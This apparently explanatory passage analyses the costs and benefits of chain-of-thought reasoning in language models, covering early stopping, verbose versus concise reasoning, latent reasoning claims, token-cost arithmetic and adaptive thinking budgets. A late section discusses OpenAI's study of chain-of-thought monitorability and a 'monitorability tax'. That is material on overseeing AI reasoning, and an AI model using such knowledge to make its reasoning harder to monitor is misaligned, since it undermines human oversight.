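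Continuing to reason can also make answers worse. After an early correct answer, between 0.8% and 20.6% of the later attempts from the same thinking phase were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of these errors come from random variation between answers, so Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points to separate that variation from the harm done by continuing. The average drop from an earlier point to a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce, so the harm is real but small.

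Reasoning can leak into the answer with these methods too. After early stops, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs of further reasoning, such as "wait" or a new thinking marker, while gpt-oss-20b showed almost none. Stopping early can also leave a correct answer with weaker support in the text, which matters if someone needs to check the reasoning as well as the answer. An automated judge rated that support on a scale from 10 to 100, and on the TruthfulQA benchmark all four methods it examined lost at least 9.8 points.

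### Content or extra computation?

Written steps may help because of their content, or because every extra token gives the model another forward pass before it answers. A shorter text with the same content may be enough if the content matters, while meaningless text should work just as well if only the extra computation matters.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid compared pairs of responses from 25 models, with one response in each pair at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A judge model checked, with all the numbers hidden, that both followed the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer responses from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones (95% interval −1.0 to 0.0), while those from five R1-Distill models were 1.9 points more accurate.

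The pairing is important because models tend to write more when they are struggling. In the data from Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% for responses of moderate length but 44.4% for the longest tenth, which doesn't show that the extra text caused the errors. *When More Is Less* does argue that excessive length is harmful, reporting that accuracy rises and then falls as CoT gets longer, and that the best length increases with difficulty and decreases with the model's ability. Both findings can be true, since adding words within a plan differs from adding steps to it.

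Wang and Reid also rewrote the same reasoning in concise and wordy versions, hid the numbers and had models complete the answer. The wordy versions typically scored 1 to 4 points higher than the concise ones, according to their judge model. In a separate test, they padded concise reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. This changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points across six models. Real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version.

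The pattern is similar in image generation. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) studied a model that writes reasoning before it produces an image. Filler of the same length as the reasoning scored 0.83, against a baseline of 0.88. The model's own 131 words of reasoning scored 1.27, and a single sentence written by another model, which correctly identified the subject, scored 1.24. Drawing the right animal requires fewer dependent steps than a proof, so this result is a poor guide to how much mathematical reasoning can be shortened.

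The evidence suggests that the content of written reasoning matters more than its length, but extra computation can also help, since some recent models gain from filler tokens. Wang and Reid conclude only that length alone cannot explain the benefit. In their paired responses, the longer ones that did better also contained more checks, so the pairs differed in more than wording.

### The claim that reasoning is latent

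*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat a model's activations as the main place where reasoning happens. This position paper sets out three rival hypotheses and tests methods based on each, using equal compute. The last column gives the benchmark where each type of method did best and its lead over the next-best type.

| Hypothesis | What mainly drives multi-step reasoning | Best result |
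|---|---|---|
| H1 | The sequence of states in the model's activations | GSM8K-Platinum, by 1.9 points |
| H2 | The content of the written CoT | HotpotQA, by 2.3 points |
| H0 | The amount of sequential computation, in any form | MATH, by 3.4 points |

GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of GSM8K. HotpotQA questions draw on several documents, and in this test the model had to use a written plan to find those documents. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, no type of method was clearly best.

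Wang also tested interventions on GSM8K-Platinum, where disabling selected activations lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a matched control did. Corrupting the written steps while preserving those activations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points less than the reverse. On HotpotQA, preserving the written plan helped more, by 1.9 points. Wang therefore proposes H1 as a default for ordinary tasks, not as a rule for every task.

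The best reply to the position paper comes from results that do not address it directly. Boppana and colleagues found that, on hard science questions, the answer could be read from the model's activations only as the model wrote. Qwen3-32B solved almost no AIME problems after He and Fan replaced its finished thinking with filler. On problems like these, the model evidently uses the written content for computation it had not already done in its activations.

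The position paper's comparison is also less favourable to latent computation than the paper's title suggests. The H0 methods that won on MATH include sampling several solutions and searching among them, and those solutions are written reasoning. Disabling activations is also an imperfect test of H1 against H2, because a written result can affect the answer only through the activations. Disabling the activations that carry a 9 removes it whether the model wrote the 9 down earlier or computed it internally.

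To estimate what omitting written reasoning saves, researchers need to see what happens when the model doesn't write it. Even if activations are the best place to study reasoning, the model may need written steps to reach the right activations.

### From accuracy to cost

This example uses 1,000 questions and a price of $10 per million output tokens, both invented round numbers. The short answers contain some visible reasoning, and the last row assumes that someone can identify every wrong answer.

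| Method | Average tokens per question | Total cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 500 | $5 | 750 |
| Thinking on every question | 6,000 | $60 | 900 |
| Short answers, then thinking on the failures | 2,000 | $20 | 900 |

Thinking on every question costs $55 more and gives 150 more correct answers:

cost per extra correct answer = (60 − 5) ÷ (900 − 750) = $0.37

Thinking on everything is worthwhile if each additional correct answer is worth more than about 37 cents and no cheaper method would provide it. At twice the token price, the threshold would be 73 cents. The average cost of a correct answer with thinking, 6.7 cents, is the wrong number for deciding whether to use it.

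Rerunning only the failures costs $5 for the short answers and $15 for thinking on 250 questions. If thinking solves every question that the short answers solved, it fixes 150 of the failures and the combination solves 900. If thinking would miss 30 of the questions that the short answers got right, it must fix 180 of the failures to reach 900 by itself, so the combination solves 930. With perfect detection, rerunning the failures therefore solves at least as many questions as thinking on everything, as long as the reruns perform as well as the original thinking run.

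Checkers are rarely perfect. Suppose one finds 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones. The user reruns 200 wrong answers and 75 right ones with thinking, for $16.50. If thinking fixes 60% of the wrong ones and spoils none of the right ones, the total is 870 correct answers for $21.50, plus the cost of the checker. Thinking on every question would give 30 more correct answers for another $38.50, or $1.28 each.

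The failures are also likely to be the harder questions, on which models think for longer. If they need 12,000 tokens each instead of 6,000, rerunning them costs $30 and the total rises from $20 to $35. A general formula for the cost per question is

cost = short answer + checking + (share rerun × thinking)

If checking is free and token use is the same across questions, this approach is cheaper than always thinking as long as the user reruns fewer than about 92% of the questions. A real estimate also has to include input tokens, because each rerun sends the prompt again, and should use the provider's current input and output prices.

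### What happens when a real system reruns its failures

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested selective reruns on Qwen3-4B. The model first attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A small classifier then decided whether the model should check its answer and repair it if necessary. The table gives the results on MATH-500, with prompts included in the token counts.

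| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First attempt with an 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

Checking selected answers was slightly more accurate than checking all of them, though the difference could be chance. It clearly reduced the number of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. But giving the model a higher token limit from the start achieved almost the same accuracy with 28% fewer tokens. Many first attempts had failed only because they ran out of tokens, so the higher limit prevented failures that would otherwise have needed repair.

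On GSM8K, the classifier selected only 3.0% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%. A longer first attempt again matched this with fewer tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Dip and colleagues recommend choosing a good initial token limit before adding a second pass.

### Overlap is not a share of tokens

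The overlap ratio of 0.87 in the first four-condition example compares gains in accuracy. It doesn't measure how many tokens either kind of reasoning uses.

Suppose a model reaches 84% accuracy using 6,000 tokens in its thinking phase and 500 in its visible steps. Removing the visible steps would save 8% of the tokens and lower accuracy to 80%. Removing the thinking phase would save 92% and lower accuracy to 70%.

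Moving the reasoning may save nothing, as happened with Claude Sonnet 5 on mathematics in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Estimating a saving requires the accuracy and token use of each condition that someone might choose in practice.

### Deciding when to think

Another way to save tokens is to predict, before the model starts, how much thinking a question needs. *Adaptive Thinking* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) bases this prediction on self-consistency, which is how often a model reaches the same answer when it solves a question several times. Li, Hou and colleagues found that low self-consistency is a sign that a question needs longer thinking.

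Measuring agreement on every new question would take a lot of computation, so their method, Sonata, predicts it instead. The researchers first run the model repeatedly on a set of training questions. They then train a small add-on to predict the agreement from the last layer's activations as the model processes the question. For each new question, Sonata sets the thinking budget from that prediction and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

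On four open models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, Sonata used 20% to 60% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy. With the same number of tokens, it improved accuracy by up to 2%. Using 20% to 60% fewer tokens would cut the $60 thinking bill in the invented example to between $24 and $48.

Agreement is an imperfect sign of correctness. A model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain, so a system of this kind may allow too little reasoning on that question. It may also allow too much on a question that the model cannot solve at any length. Before adopting such a method, a user should count the answers that improve separately from those that get worse.

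*Learning When to Think* also used reinforcement learning to train R1-style models to decide whether to reason explicitly. It started from the observation that an ellipsis in the prompt made such models sometimes think and sometimes skip thinking, so training could compare both kinds of response.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A larger model usually does more latent computation for each token. If a smaller model can match its performance by writing more, the extra tokens can partly make up for less latent computation per token.

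OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. OpenAI trained them all by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at higher effort could roughly match a larger model at low effort. The smaller model needed more total computation, but its reasoning was easier to monitor.

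OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Using it for more thinking from the large model instead gives slightly better capability but less monitorable reasoning. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on tasks similar to those in training, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which may be longer when a small model writes many more tokens.

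The result compares different models, so it does not show that one model could replace its written steps with internal computation. It does suggest that the model that writes the fewest tokens may not cost the least. If a large model costs $10 per million output tokens and a small one costs $2, the small model is cheaper as long as it writes less than five times as many tokens. Prices also include the provider's margin, so a model that uses more computation can still be cheaper for the user.
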